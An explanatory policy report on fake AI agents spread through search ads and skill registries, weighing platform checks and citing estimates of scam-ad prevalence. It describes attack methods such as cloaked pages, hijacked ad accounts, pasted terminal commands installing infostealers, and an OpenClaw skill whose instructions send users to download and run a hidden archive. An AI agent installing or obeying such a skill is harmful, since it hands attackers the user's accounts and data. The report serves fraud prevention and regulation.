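# The duties of advertising and distribution platforms for fraudulent AI agents they promote

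## What is a fraudulent AI agent, and who stands between it and its victims?

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and acts for its user, for example by running commands on a computer, using the user's accounts or spending the user's money. A fraudulent AI agent is a product offered as an AI agent, or as an add-on to one, that deceives the person who installs or buys it. Criminals and dishonest sellers often reach victims through other companies' ad platforms and distribution platforms. Ad platforms, such as Google and Meta, sell advertising space and decide by auction which ads people see. Distribution platforms are the app stores, marketplaces and registries from which people, or their agents, get software. Malvertising is security researchers' term for paid advertising that spreads malware or leads people to fraud.

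There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI emphasizes completing a task independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own steps and tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already on the market, includes systems that can reliably make three tool calls (uses of an outside program or service) without step-by-step instructions. This cut-off matters less for fraud than for research, because a counterfeit may have no abilities at all and the damage comes from what the buyer believes the product is and needs.

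That belief is why a fake agent can do more harm than a fake shop. Before the 2026 holiday season, Malay Mail's *Too good to be true?* (2026) warned shoppers about AI-generated scams selling things that do not exist. A shopper who falls for one loses the price of the order and perhaps the card details. Someone who installs an agent expects to hand over much more. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, attributes the popularity of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, partly to its access to local files and systems and its links to messaging apps. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises keeping even the genuine product off ordinary work and personal computers, because it acts with whatever accounts and permissions it finds there. A fake can request the same access without seeming unusual, whereas a careful shopper might be put off by a shoe shop that requested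 an email password. The loss also has no obvious limit, because an attacker who has the logins can keep using them, and Microsoft notes that the activity often looks like legitimate automation.

### Three kinds of fraud

A counterfeit agent is malware, or a scam page, that poses as a well-known agent. Kaspersky's *Malware disguised as AI agents* describes one from March 2026. People who searched for "Claude Code download" to install Anthropic's coding agent saw a sponsored link above the ordinary results. It led to a close copy of the genuine documentation, which told them to copy and run a command. The genuine Claude Code is installed the same way, but the command on the fake page installed AMOS on Macs or Amatera on Windows PCs, both of which steal data. Such campaigns have continued. The Hacker News' *Fake AI Attacks Spread Across US Companies* (2026) reports that ANY.RUN, which runs a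 service for testing suspicious files, linked 1,258 public analyses to fake AI products between April and October. That figure counts tests rather than victims, and ANY.RUN has tools to sell.

A harmful add-on targets people who already have a genuine agent. Agents such as OpenClaw accept add-ons called skills, which contain instructions and code that give the agent a new ability. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, examined a skill whose own file contained no malware. The file contained instructions telling Windows users to download a password-protected archive from an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, unpack it and run the program inside. Several security vendors' scanners flagged that program as malicious.

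The third kind is a real product that its seller markets on false claims. In August 2025 the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2025), sued Air AI, which had told small businesses that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff and earn them large sums. The agency said that some buyers lost as much as $250,000 and that the company rarely honoured its refund guarantee. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) adds that the disputed claims included the tool's ability to operate autonomously, so Air AI was selling the product as an agent. The case was settled in 2026 with a ban on marketing business opportunities and an $18 million judgment, of which the operators must pay $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. Such a small recovery from the seller helps explain why people ask what the companies that carried the ads could have done.

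Which check can stop a fraudulent agent depends on the kind of fraud. A brand authorisation check, which confirms that an advertiser or publisher may use the name of the product it offers, should stop the fake Claude Code, since Anthropic never gave the advertiser permission. It would not have caught Air AI, which traded under its own name, and neither would a malware scan. Catching Air AI required comparing the promised earnings with what customers earned. The FTC dates the conduct from at least February 2023 and sued about two and a half years after that date.

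Scammers' own use of AI, for instance to write or talk to victims, is not the same as offering a fraudulent agent, because the victim does not think they are getting an agent. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* separates the two in its review of a year of the security company's cases. Of 38 cases, 35 involved the abuse of AI products and brands, 30 of them fake AI software, and only three involved attackers who used AI as a tool. The three are probably an undercount, since it is hard to tell from the receiving end whether an attacker used AI. A genuine assistant that sends its user to a fake shop, as described in CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), is also different, because the agent is real but mistaken.

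### The path of an ad

To place an ad like the one for the fake Claude Code, a buyer first needs an account with the ad platform, which gives the platform a chance to check the buyer's legal identity. This check is called advertiser verification. Google's *Advertiser verification* describes a gradual rollout that will eventually cover every advertiser. For now, Google selects accounts for reasons that include suspicious behaviour, work in fields such as finance, and ads on searches for brand names. It pauses some of these accounts until they finish verification and lets others keep advertising in the meantime, so an ad can run before Google has verified who bought it.

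The buyer must then pay. A card issuer can see whether someone has reported the card stolen, and the platform can see whether the same card paid for an account it has suspended. Google often re-verifies advertisers who change their billing details.

A criminal can skip both stages by stealing an existing account. AdExchanger's *Google Ad Buyers Are (Still) Being Duped By Sophisticated Account Takeover Scams* describes how advertising agency staff searched for Google's login page, clicked a sponsored link to a copy of it, entered their passwords and approved a security prompt that came from another country, most often Brazil. The thieves locked them out and spent the clients' money, some of it on more phishing ads. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Help Wanted* (2025) describes a group in Vietnam that steals accounts using fake job postings aimed at digital marketing workers. A stolen account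 comes with its owner's name, billing and history, and Push Security observes that this established trust, or a high spending limit, often delays detection. Only the owner and the platform are in a position to notice the theft. Google told AdExchanger that its teams secure compromised accounts and restore access. The three ad buyers in the article said that they had alerted Google and that Google had not alerted them.

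The next step is review. According to Google's *About the ad review process*, it starts automatically when someone creates or edits an ad, covers the text, keywords, images and destination, and usually ends within one business day. Google (2025) says that both AI and people take part, and that they also draw on user complaints and regulators' warnings. For a counterfeit agent, the most important part is the destination check, which examines the page or file that an ad or listing leads to, at approval and again later. The later check is needed because the advertiser controls the server that hosts the page and can change the page without editing the ad, so the change doesn't restart Google's review the way an edit to the ad would.

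The advertiser can also use cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to the platform's reviewers and a different one to the public. A server can choose which page to show based on where a visitor comes from or what device they use. Google's *Circumventing systems* gives the example of a site that displays clothing to Google and sells guns to everyone else. Google suspends accounts for cloaking without prior warning, but it first has to see the page a victim would see, which cloaking is designed to prevent.

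Once an ad is eligible, it competes in an auction whenever someone types a matching search. The platform then knows which brand the person is looking for and which account is bidding, so this is a good point to check whether the brand has authorised the advertiser. Google does some of this, since advertising on brand searches can trigger verification and Google may ask for documents about business relationships. But verifying that a furniture company is genuine does not show that it is authorised to offer Claude Code. A strict authorisation rule would also block some resellers, reviewers and competitors who have honest reasons to advertise on a brand's name.

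When the ad appears, it carries a disclosure with the advertiser's name and location, where anyone could spot a mismatch. Malwarebytes' *The great Google Ads heist* describes ads posing as Google Ads itself, where the menu beside the ad named an unrelated advertiser whose account the criminals had taken over. A person in a hurry to install something is unlikely to open that menu. The brand's owner has more reason to look, and Google's public Ads Transparency Center lets anyone search an advertiser's ads. None of these checks covers the unpaid results lower down the page. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining poisoned SERP*, distinguishes fraudulent ads from results that attackers push up the rankings by manipulation or by hacking other people's sites. Those results involve no ad account or ad review, so duties on advertising would not reach them.

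The click may pass through a tracker, a tool that counts clicks and can also redirect the visitor. The landing page has its own host. In Kaspersky's case this was Squarespace, an ordinary website builder whose good reputation helped the page get past anti-phishing filters. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026) reports a case that was harder to detect, in which the ads led to shared conversations on the real Claude.ai site. Checking the web address would not have revealed the fraud, so someone had to read the page, which both Google and Anthropic could have done.

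When the victim runs the command, the last safeguards are the operating system and any security software. Sophos found that ordinary detection of suspicious downloads and malware behaviour was decisive in the impersonation cases it reviewed, but those cases involved customers who pay for monitoring, which most people at home don't have.

### The path of a listing

A marketplace listing goes through fewer intermediaries. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, is a useful example because its procedure is public. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a publisher signs in and uploads a skill or a plugin (a packaged extension) under an owner's name. ClawHub checks that the account may publish for that owner, validates the name, version and files, and keeps the release out of search and installation until it passes automated security checks. The instructions mention no payment, so there is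 no payment card to trace.

The check on names establishes who controls a name on ClawHub, but not their legal identity. For example, only someone with access to the OpenClaw account can publish a plugin whose package name begins with "@openclaw". If another publisher has already claimed a company's name, the company has to ask the staff for it and provide proof.

The security checks examine the product. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, they mainly test whether its name, description, requested powers and actual contents fit together. That is a sensible test for agents, since many honest skills need passwords or run commands. OpenClaw adds that an audit is "not a guarantee". A registry has one large advantage over an ad platform because it holds the file it checks, so a publisher cannot show reviewers one version and users another. The skill that VirusTotal examined got round this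 by keeping its malware in an archive on GitHub. ClawHub can read the instruction to download the archive, but the archive's owner can replace it after the audit.

A person or an AI agent then finds the listing and installs it. Microsoft warns that an agent with permissive settings can install a skill without human approval, in which case no person sees the publisher's name or the audit result. People who do check can also be misled. Sophos found a fake extension for Perplexity, an AI search product, in the Chrome Web Store with 10,000 users and a 4.7-star rating.

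The remaining safeguards apply after a listing is published. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report malicious listings, misleading descriptions and impersonation, and staff can hide a listing, ban its publisher or revoke upload credentials.

### From checks to duties

Reports come late because someone has to see the fraud first, and that person is often a victim. Lawmakers still often start with notice and action, a duty to act on illegal content once someone has reported it. This costs a platform less than checking everything in advance, and it spares honest advertisers the delay.

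Checks before publication can prevent the first loss, depending on what they examine. Advertiser verification covers who is offering the product, as does trader traceability, the EU duty on online marketplaces to collect and check the identity of business sellers. A criminal with a hijacked account passes these checks in the owner's name. Destination checks and security audits cover the product itself, but cloaking can evade them. A platform that does only one kind of check remains exposed to the method that evades it.

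The law also determines who pays when the checks fail. Intermediary immunity shields a platform from liability for what others post on it. Loss-shifting instead makes a platform or bank bear some of a fraud victim's loss, and lets the company decide which checks are worth the money. Any duty may also cause displacement, where fraud moves to another country or platform when one tightens its rules. If a rule drives fake agents from Google to a smaller ad network, Google's own figures would overstate how much the rule achieved.

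The question is which of these checks the law should require, and whether each duty should fall on the ad platform, the marketplace, or one of the banks, website hosts and AI companies that also handle a fake agent before it reaches the victim.

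## How have fake AI agents been advertised since 2025?

Nearly all the fake AI agents that security researchers have found in search ads since late 2025 resemble the Claude Code ad that Kaspersky described. A sponsored result above the genuine one leads to a copied installation page, which contains a command that installs malware. The campaigns differ mainly in who paid for the ad and whose website hosted the page, and which check could have stopped them depends largely on those two details.

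### What searchers saw, and what they lost

In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows the visitor an invented problem, such as an error message, and offers a fix that involves pasting a command into the terminal, where the computer runs typed instructions. Push Security's *InstallFix* describes a variant for software downloads. The attackers don't need to invent a problem, because the visitor came to install something and many respectable developer tools install through a pasted command. To spot the fraud, the visitor would have to read the web address inside the command, which the attackers often encode so that it looks like random characters. On some of the pages that Push Security examined, clicking anything else led to the genuine site, so a victim could run the malicious command and never learn what had happened.

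Push Security found that the fake Claude Code pages of March 2026 spread only through Google ads, which appeared on searches such as "Claude Code install". By 16 March it had also found fake pages for NotebookLM, Google's research assistant. Kaspersky saw the Claude Code ads in Romania and Brazil, and found similar ads that used OpenClaw and Doubao, a popular Chinese AI assistant, as bait.

Most of the malware is infostealers, programs that copy valuable data from a computer and send it to the attackers. Amatera, which the March campaign installed on Windows, takes browser data, crypto-wallet details and information from the user's folder. Its makers sell it by subscription, so the people who buy the ads do not need to know how to write malware. Kaspersky identifies the Mac program as AMOS, but Bitdefender's *Windows and macOS Malware Spreads via Fake “Claude Code” Google Ads* describes it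 as a backdoor that gives attackers remote control of the machine and shares some features with AMOS.

A developer's computer is a particularly good target. AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* points out that such a computer may hold the keys to company code and cloud servers, which could let a thief slip malicious code into widely used software.

### Who paid for the ads

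Several campaigns ran from accounts that Google had verified. According to Graphika's *Malicious Commands*, in late 2025 a verified advertiser called CoinSun OÜ ran about 400 ads for a fake version of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. CoinSun was an Estonian company that dated from 2019 but had no significant revenue or employees. Verification worked in a narrow sense, since the company existed and Google knew its name. A brand authorisation check would have caught the ads, because CoinSun could hardly have shown that OpenAI had appointed it to distribute the browser. Checking Estonia's public records might also have led Google to ask who was paying for the ads.

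404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers*, published in March 2026, describes what a reader, Dan Foley, found when he was trying to connect Claude Code to his GitHub account. He searched for "github plugin claude code", and the top result was a sponsored link titled "Install Claude Code - Claude Code Docs". It led to a copy, hosted on Squarespace, of Anthropic's help pages. Google's ad records listed the buyer as "Enhancv R&D" of Bulgaria and marked it as verified. It isn't clear whether the hackers had set up that account or taken it over.

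Foley decoded the address hidden in the Mac command and found that it led to an unrelated site, which ThreatFox, a public malware database, had recently linked to a credential stealer. Foley reported the ad to Google, which removed it and suspended the account. A brand authorisation check would have caught this ad too. A destination check might have caught it by decoding the address and looking it up in a malware database. Software can do both, but the lookup only works if someone has already reported the address, and ThreatFox's entry may have been newer than the ad.

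Other ads seem to have run from stolen accounts. Bitdefender traced a fake Claude Code ad from the March campaign to a real Malaysian company and believes that attackers had broken into the company's account. Google has since deactivated it. In such cases, it is useful to check for unusual account behaviour, such as a login from a new country or sudden ads for a product the company has never sold.

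ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) summarises the latest case, which the security company Cato Networks reported on 19 November. Fake ads for Claude Code, for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and for Homebrew, a free tool for installing software on Macs, ran under the names of real businesses unrelated to software, including a nutrition company. One Codex ad still contained some health-product text from the business whose account ran it. Cato can't prove that criminals had hijacked the accounts, but I doubt that the nutrition company was advertising coding agents itself.

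Software that compared each account's new ads with its old ones would probably have flagged the switch. But honest firms also move into new lines of business, and some of their ads would be delayed for human review.

All of these are ads that got through, so they can't show how many criminals verification turned away.

### Where the links led

Graphika saw a spike in fraudulent ads in April 2026 on searches such as "get claude code" and "claude design". One of the sites behind them was already on the list of malicious addresses that Push Security had published in March. Checking ad destinations against published lists should have stopped any later ad for that site. However, Graphika found that scammers had registered many of their domains only days before the ads appeared, and Push Security considers its own list of limited value because attackers replace their sites so quickly. Ad platforms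 could refuse software ads that lead to very new domains, but that would delay honest start-ups, and criminals could get round it by putting their pages on an old and respected host.

*Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes the best-measured campaign, which Trend Micro tracked from 8 April to 14 June. For the first month the attackers mostly used GitLab, a code-hosting service that also offers free web pages, and went through 92 addresses there. Most of these imitated Claude products, and others imitated Codex, Perplexity and Cursor, an AI code editor. One of the addresses is also among Graphika's April examples, so the two companies were probably watching the same campaign, at least in part.

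Many of the GitLab addresses contained "claude" or a close misspelling of it, which was a strong clue to the fraud because Anthropic doesn't run the site. A brand authorisation check that looked for brand names in the destination address, as well as in the ad, would have caught most of them.

On 6 May the campaign moved to claude.ai itself. The attackers used Claude's public sharing links to publish conversations that looked like "Apple Support" guidance, with steps for opening the terminal and pasting a command, and bought Google ads that linked to them. Trend Micro counted at least 45 such conversations in the first wave and 61 in the next, when the attackers also used 33 new Google ad campaigns. The command installed MacSync, an infostealer that takes browser passwords and cookies, server login keys and crypto-wallet files, but stops if it finds a Russian keyboard setting. After Trend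 Micro's report, Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the conversations and began adding safeguards to the sharing feature.

Attackers had already tried the idea in February, when AdGuard found ads on searches for Homebrew. The ads imitated Homebrew rather than an AI agent, and used Claude only for its web address. They linked to artifacts, which are pages that people make with Claude and can publish on claude.ai. Two of these pages together drew about 25,000 views, according to their own counters. The more viewed page had around 10,000 when AdGuard began monitoring the campaign on 11 February and roughly 21,000 when Anthropic took it down, 16 hours after AdGuard's report. About half of its views therefore came after AdGuard had noticed the fraud. By 13 February the attackers were using the same trick with Evernote, a note-taking service.

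AdGuard says that the advertisers were verified and describes them as fake entities. Push Security, apparently describing the same campaign, says that the ads ran through hijacked accounts. Either way, verifying advertisers would not have been enough. An ad platform could instead require anyone who advertises a claude.ai address to show that they have Anthropic's permission. This would have stopped both the February and the May ads, and would inconvenience only the few honest people who want to pay to promote their own shared pages. The same rule would be much less useful for GitLab or Squarespace, where most pages belong to customers and advertising them is normal.

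Anthropic could also have acted. Trend Micro recommends that it look for shared conversations that contain terminal commands and receive visitors from paid ads. This seems practical because the campaign's links carried Google's ad-tracking codes, which the owner of the destination site can read. AdGuard adds that the notice identifying the page as user-written was small and did not appear on phones.

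Fake AI agents have also been advertised on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Huntress found there on 21 and 22 July. People who searched for "Claude Desktop app" saw a sponsored link to the real claude.ai domain, where an artifact imitated Anthropic's download page. Its download button sent them through a chain of other sites to a program containing SectopRAT, which gives attackers remote access and collects passwords, card details and files. Anthropic removed the artifact on 22 July, after Huntress reported it. The rule on claude.ai addresses would have worked here as well, and so would a destination check that followed the download button, since the file came from the attackers' own domain.

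Following an ad's link doesn't always reveal the fraud. *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign* (Osmani and Waizel, 2026) examines sponsored results for "codex macos download" that led to Google Sites, Google's free website builder, so Google both sold the ad and hosted the page. The page displayed harmful content from a separate server, which the attackers controlled and could change at any time. In one version, visitors who weren't using a Mac saw a harmless page. The attackers also put the fake installer at a slightly misspelt address and a harmless product page at the correctly spelt one, where a researcher would be likely to look first. To catch this, a destination check would have to load the page as a Mac user arriving from the ad, include anything the page pulls in from elsewhere, and repeat the visit later. Requiring brand authorisation would be simpler,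 because it doesn't depend on seeing the page.

Attackers keep adding steps between the ad and the fake page. In October, *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described a route that combined Google ads, Bing redirects and fake Claude Code pages to reach Mac users on company devices.

### How many people did this reach?

Most of the available figures count visits, and a visitor may leave without running anything. Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but it bases this on traffic counts, which total 2,530 across the six waves. About two-thirds of the traffic came from the Asia-Pacific region, and 30.5% came from Taiwan alone. Trend Micro thinks the attackers may have aimed their ads there, since Google lets advertisers choose locations. The pattern might also reflect where Trend Micro, a Japanese company, has many of its customers.

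Unlike the other sources, Huntress counted compromised organisations. It found at least 29 in two days. The page had a little over 7,100 views, so about one organisation was compromised for every 245 views. The true rate is probably higher, since Huntress can't have seen every infection.

Sophos has the best data on how common fake AI products are among attacks involving AI. Between July 2025 and June 2026, its staff tagged 86 customer cases for AI involvement. They reviewed each one and found 34 genuine attacks, 27 cases where an AI keyword appeared only incidentally, and 25 where a legitimate AI developer tool had set off an alarm. Sophos then added four cases that its analysts had found by other means, for the total of 38 already mentioned. Of these, 30 involved fake AI software, and attackers used the Claude name in 26.

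Three of the four added cases are the only cases in which attackers used AI as a tool, and the fourth is a fake Claude site. If Sophos counted that site among its 30 impersonation cases, 29 of the 34 confirmed cases (85%) involved fake AI software.

Sophos says that victims often arrived through a malicious ad or manipulated search results but doesn't give separate numbers, so the 30 cases shouldn't all be counted as advertising cases. Four customers had installed the fake Perplexity extension from the Chrome Web Store, and the extension passed their searches through the attackers' servers. Push Security reports that search engines led people to four in five of the ClickFix pages it intercepts, but this figure also combines ads with ordinary results and includes lures unrelated to AI. Sophos also doesn't give its total number of cases, so its figures can't be used to compare the risk from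 fake agents with the risk from other malware.

Even so, the concentration on a single brand in the Sophos figures suggests that a brand authorisation check could be useful without covering every trademark. If Google and Microsoft had applied one only to Claude and a few other AI names, it would have covered most of the cases described so far. The 25 false alarms in the same figures suggest a problem with testing ad destinations by their behaviour. Genuine agents run commands and download code, so security software can mistake them for malware, and an ad platform that used such tests would probably block some honest developers.

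### A real company with false claims

The FTC sued Air AI, a seller of "conversational AI" that, according to the complaint, found customers through online advertising, including on social media, and by telephone. The company sold coaching materials, a package of services called the Air AI Access Card, and licences to resell its services. The FTC alleges that it told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and promised refunds to anyone who did not make a set amount, typically two or three times their investment. The FTC puts the total taken at roughly $19 million.

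The product also fell short as an agent. According to the complaint, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), the software worked only after customers had written out answers to every potential question in advance, which made it "nearly impossible to use". The FTC announced the settlement on 24 March 2026 (National Law Review, *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges*, 2026). The operators must pay $50,000 for consumer relief, about a quarter of one percent of the $19 million. The FTC's proposed order would bar them from making earnings claims without evidence, and it will have the force of law once a judge signs it.

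A platform would have needed to check Air AI's claims to catch it. The FTC's Business Opportunity Rule already requires sellers to give buyers a disclosure document and a statement supporting any earnings claim, and the FTC alleges that Air AI failed to provide them. Even a platform that reviews most ads within a day could ask for these documents before running any ad that promises income from an AI agent.

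A dishonest seller could send false documents, but a written record of its false figures would help a regulator later. Honest sellers would face some paperwork, and the platform would need staff who could judge it. The bigger gap is telephone sales, which Air AI also used. A seller can keep its ads vague and make its large promises on the call, which the ad platform isn't part of.

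## How much online advertising is fraudulent?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of online advertising that is fraudulent. Estimates for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, range from about 2% to 31%, mostly because the people making them counted different things. Google sold most of the ads for fake agents described so far, but it has published only counts of the ads it stopped, which aren't enough to work out what share of the ads people see is fraudulent.

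### Meta's internal estimates

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents showing that Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion. The Pulitzer Prizes have republished the article. The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to the Gulf Times reprint, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

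The $16 billion also includes ads for illegal gambling, sexual services and banned medical products, which are not always fraudulent. An unlicensed casino, for example, may still pay its winners. The documents also give narrower figures. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that it earned about $7 billion a year from them, a little over 4% of its 2024 revenue. Meta reported about 3.5 billion daily users in mid-2025, so the average user would see roughly four such ads a day.

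Meta replied that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and that it had later found the true number to be lower, but it did not give Reuters the new number. It told Platformer only that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue (*Meta has a scam problem*), which could mean 9% or 1%. In the reply that Reuters quotes, Meta complains generally that the documents were selective but does not address the 15 billion or $7 billion figures.

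Meta's objection is plausible, because the company says it made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and a team that wants a budget has a reason to estimate high. But Meta's managers took the estimate seriously enough to use it to set targets of 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

Some groups of advertisers also differ greatly from the average. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had attributed about 19% of its Chinese advertising revenue, or more than $3 billion, to scams and other banned content. Chinese advertisers brought in just over a tenth of Meta's revenue but, by Meta's own estimate, accounted for about a quarter of all its ads for scams and banned products. The rate for AI tools could be just as far above or below the average.

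### What Google counts

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives much larger numbers. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. It linked 602 million of those ads (about 7%) and 4 million of those accounts (about 16%) to scams. It restricted another 4.8 billion ads, allowing them to run only in some circumstances.

These are enforcement counts, which measure how much a platform has stopped. Prevalence is the share of the ads people see that are fraudulent. A platform with a high enforcement count could have low prevalence because its filters work, or high prevalence because criminals flood it with ads.

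Google's closest figure to a prevalence estimate is its claim that it stopped over 99% of bad ads before anyone saw them. One passage of the report gives this as a share of the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed. Another passage and the accompanying post, Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, give it as a share of all ads that break the rules. Google can know only the first share, because it does not know how many bad ads it missed. The fake Claude Code ads that researchers reported, for example, would have entered its count only after Google acted on them. Even if the 99% covers only ads that Google blocked or removed, people could have seen up to 83 million of those ads before Google removed them.

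The trend in abuse is also unclear, because the numbers of stopped ads and suspended accounts moved in opposite directions. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Google stopped 5.5 billion ads in 2023 and 5.1 billion in 2024, and the 2025 figure was about 63% higher than the 2024 one. Account suspensions fell by more than a third, from 39.2 million in 2024 to 24.9 million in 2025.

Google attributes the rise in removed ads to better detection. Its AI models now review most new search ads of the main type as soon as advertisers submit them, and it cut mistaken suspensions by 80%. Better detection may well explain the rise, but more fraud would also have increased removals. An advertiser whose ad fails an instant review can also change a few words and resubmit it, and Google doesn't explain whether it counts each attempt.

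Google's breakdown by policy doesn't show how many of these ads were for fake software. The largest category is "abusing the ad network", with 1.29 billion ads, followed by breaches of the rules on personalised ads, with 755 million. Misrepresentation accounts for 421.5 million and trademark violations for 372.7 million. A fake Claude Code ad could fall under several of these categories, and there is no separate one for malware or AI products. The categories add up to about 5.3 billion ads, and Google warns that they overlap, so the breakdown leaves at least 3 billion ads unexplained.

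### Why the platforms' numbers can't be compared

Meta told Fortune (2026) that it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, about a quarter of Google's 602 million. Platformer made a similar comparison with earlier figures and took it as a sign that Meta does less than its peers, though it also noted that no platform publishes how common scams are. The comparison is weak evidence, because Google might remove more ads by looking harder, receiving more scam ads, or counting every variation of an ad separately. Meta's own documents contain better evidence. An April 2025 review of online forums used by fraudsters concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. But the review was based on what fraudsters tell each other, and it gives no rate for either company.

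An enforcement count gives the same weight to an ad that Google blocked before anyone saw it as to one that thousands of people saw. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes the work of Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group whose reports platforms must prioritize under EU law. In 2025 its reports led Meta to take down 26,255 Facebook pages with an estimated 5.9 million ads. Debunk.org estimates that those ads had a combined reach of about 2.34 billion, or roughly 400 per ad.

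Meta also told Fortune that users reported scam ads over 55% less often per ad view. This is closer to a measure of exposure, because it allows for the number of ads shown. However, reports would also fall if scams became more convincing or if users decided that reporting was pointless. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults the tools that Meta gives people for reporting scam ads.

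### Independent measurements

The largest outside study is *The Scam Ad Machine* (Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues, 2026), by Gen, a security company that sells Norton antivirus software. The researchers used Meta's public ad library to collect 14.57 million ads with English text that Meta showed in the EU and UK over 23 days. They checked where the ads led and classified 4.51 million (31%) as leading to scams, phishing or malware.

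That is the headline figure, but the scam ads received only 304 million of the 10.76 billion impressions (showings of an ad to one person), or 2.8%. The average scam ad appeared about 67 times, compared with about 1,040 times for other ads. Scammers seem to launch large numbers of near-identical ads, most of which hardly anyone sees.

The top ten scam advertisers ran 56% of the scam ads, but those ads received 58 million impressions, or 19% of the scam total. Banning all ten would therefore have removed about a fifth of scam impressions, although Corrons and colleagues hold a small number of advertisers responsible for most of the harm because of their share of ads.

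Gen sells protection against scams, and it doesn't report how often its classification is wrong. The ad library is also incomplete. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that when a platform removes an ad for breaking the rules, the library must stop showing its content. Collecting ads daily helps, but Gen could still miss an ad that Meta removed quickly or cleared from the library's search results. Advertisers are even harder to identify. *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*, from the Austrian media regulator KommAustria, found that Meta does not verify the name in the library's "payer" field, where fraudsters have entered random digits, other companies' brands and even "facebook". If one group used many names, Gen's top ten would understate how concentrated the fraud is.

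The Independent's *Revealed* reports a much higher estimate from Juniper Research, that people in the UK saw 95 billion scam ads on social media in 2025, or around one in ten of the ads shown to them. Gen's UK figures, scaled up to a year, come to only about 2.5 billion. Most of that gap comes from coverage. Gen's whole sample, including legitimate ads, amounts to about 470 million impressions a day across the EU and UK, whereas Juniper's numbers imply 2.6 billion a day in the UK alone. The scam shares, 2.8% for Gen and about 10% for Juniper, are a fairer comparison. Juniper did the work for Revolut, a banking app with an interest in who gets the blame for fraud. Juniper's report also cites leaked Meta documents, so its estimate may not be fully independent of Meta's own.

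Academic studies are smaller or narrower, but their methods are easier to see. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines advertorials, ads that imitate news articles. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the researchers visited 450 news websites five times from each of three locations, two in the EU and one in the US, and collected 186,124 ad links. Their software flagged a link only if the page looked like an advertorial and security services gave its domain a suspicious profile. More than 10,000 links (over 5%) met both conditions. In each location, just over a third of the news sites carried at least one flagged link.

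The researchers describe the 5% figure as a lower bound, and the true share may be much higher. When they checked a random sample by hand, everything the software had flagged was a problematic advertorial, but the software had found only 60% of the problematic advertorials in the sample. People judged 31% of the distinct pages in that sample to be problematic advertorials, and 16% of the ads in an earlier sample of 1,000. Missed cases alone don't explain the gap between those figures and 5%. Repeated links to the same page may account for some of it, since the 31% counts each page once. Not every misleading advertorial is a fraud, because the buyer may receive a real but overpriced product.

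The most careful measure of the ads individuals see is older. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues paid 132 US Facebook users to install a browser extension that recorded the ads in their feeds for three months. The study ran from November 2021 to September 2022. People then classified 32,587 of the ads, visiting the advertiser's website and reading reviews before calling an ad deceptive, and judged 1.8% to be deceptive. Older participants were more likely to see deceptive ads, and 36 participants, about a quarter of the panel, received 80% of the deceptive impressions, so a typical user's exposure is a poor guide to that of the people most at risk.

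Some studies can't be used to estimate what share of online advertising is fraudulent. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* searched for scams among the biggest spenders on US political ads on Meta between April and July 2025. That is a sensible way to find scams, but those spenders are not typical of advertisers in general.

| Who made the estimate | Share | Share of what | What counted |
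| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, internally | 10.1% | 2024 revenue | Scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods |
| Meta, internally | About 4% | 2024 revenue | Scam ads with clear signs of fraud |
| Corrons and colleagues | 31% | English-text Meta ads in the EU and UK | Links to scams, phishing or malware |
| Corrons and colleagues | 2.8% | Impressions of those ads | Links to scams, phishing or malware |
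| Juniper Research | About 10% | Social media ads shown in the UK, 2025 | Scam ads |
| Papadogiannakis and colleagues | Over 5% | Ad links on 450 news sites | Deceptive advertorials on suspicious domains |
| Ali and colleagues | 1.8% | Ads seen by 132 US Facebook users, 2021–22 | Deceptive ads |

The most reasonable estimate seems to be that 2% to 10% of the ads people see on Meta are fraudulent, with the lower half of that range more likely if only clear fraud counts. The fraudulent share of ads submitted, which is the relevant figure for ad review, could be much higher.

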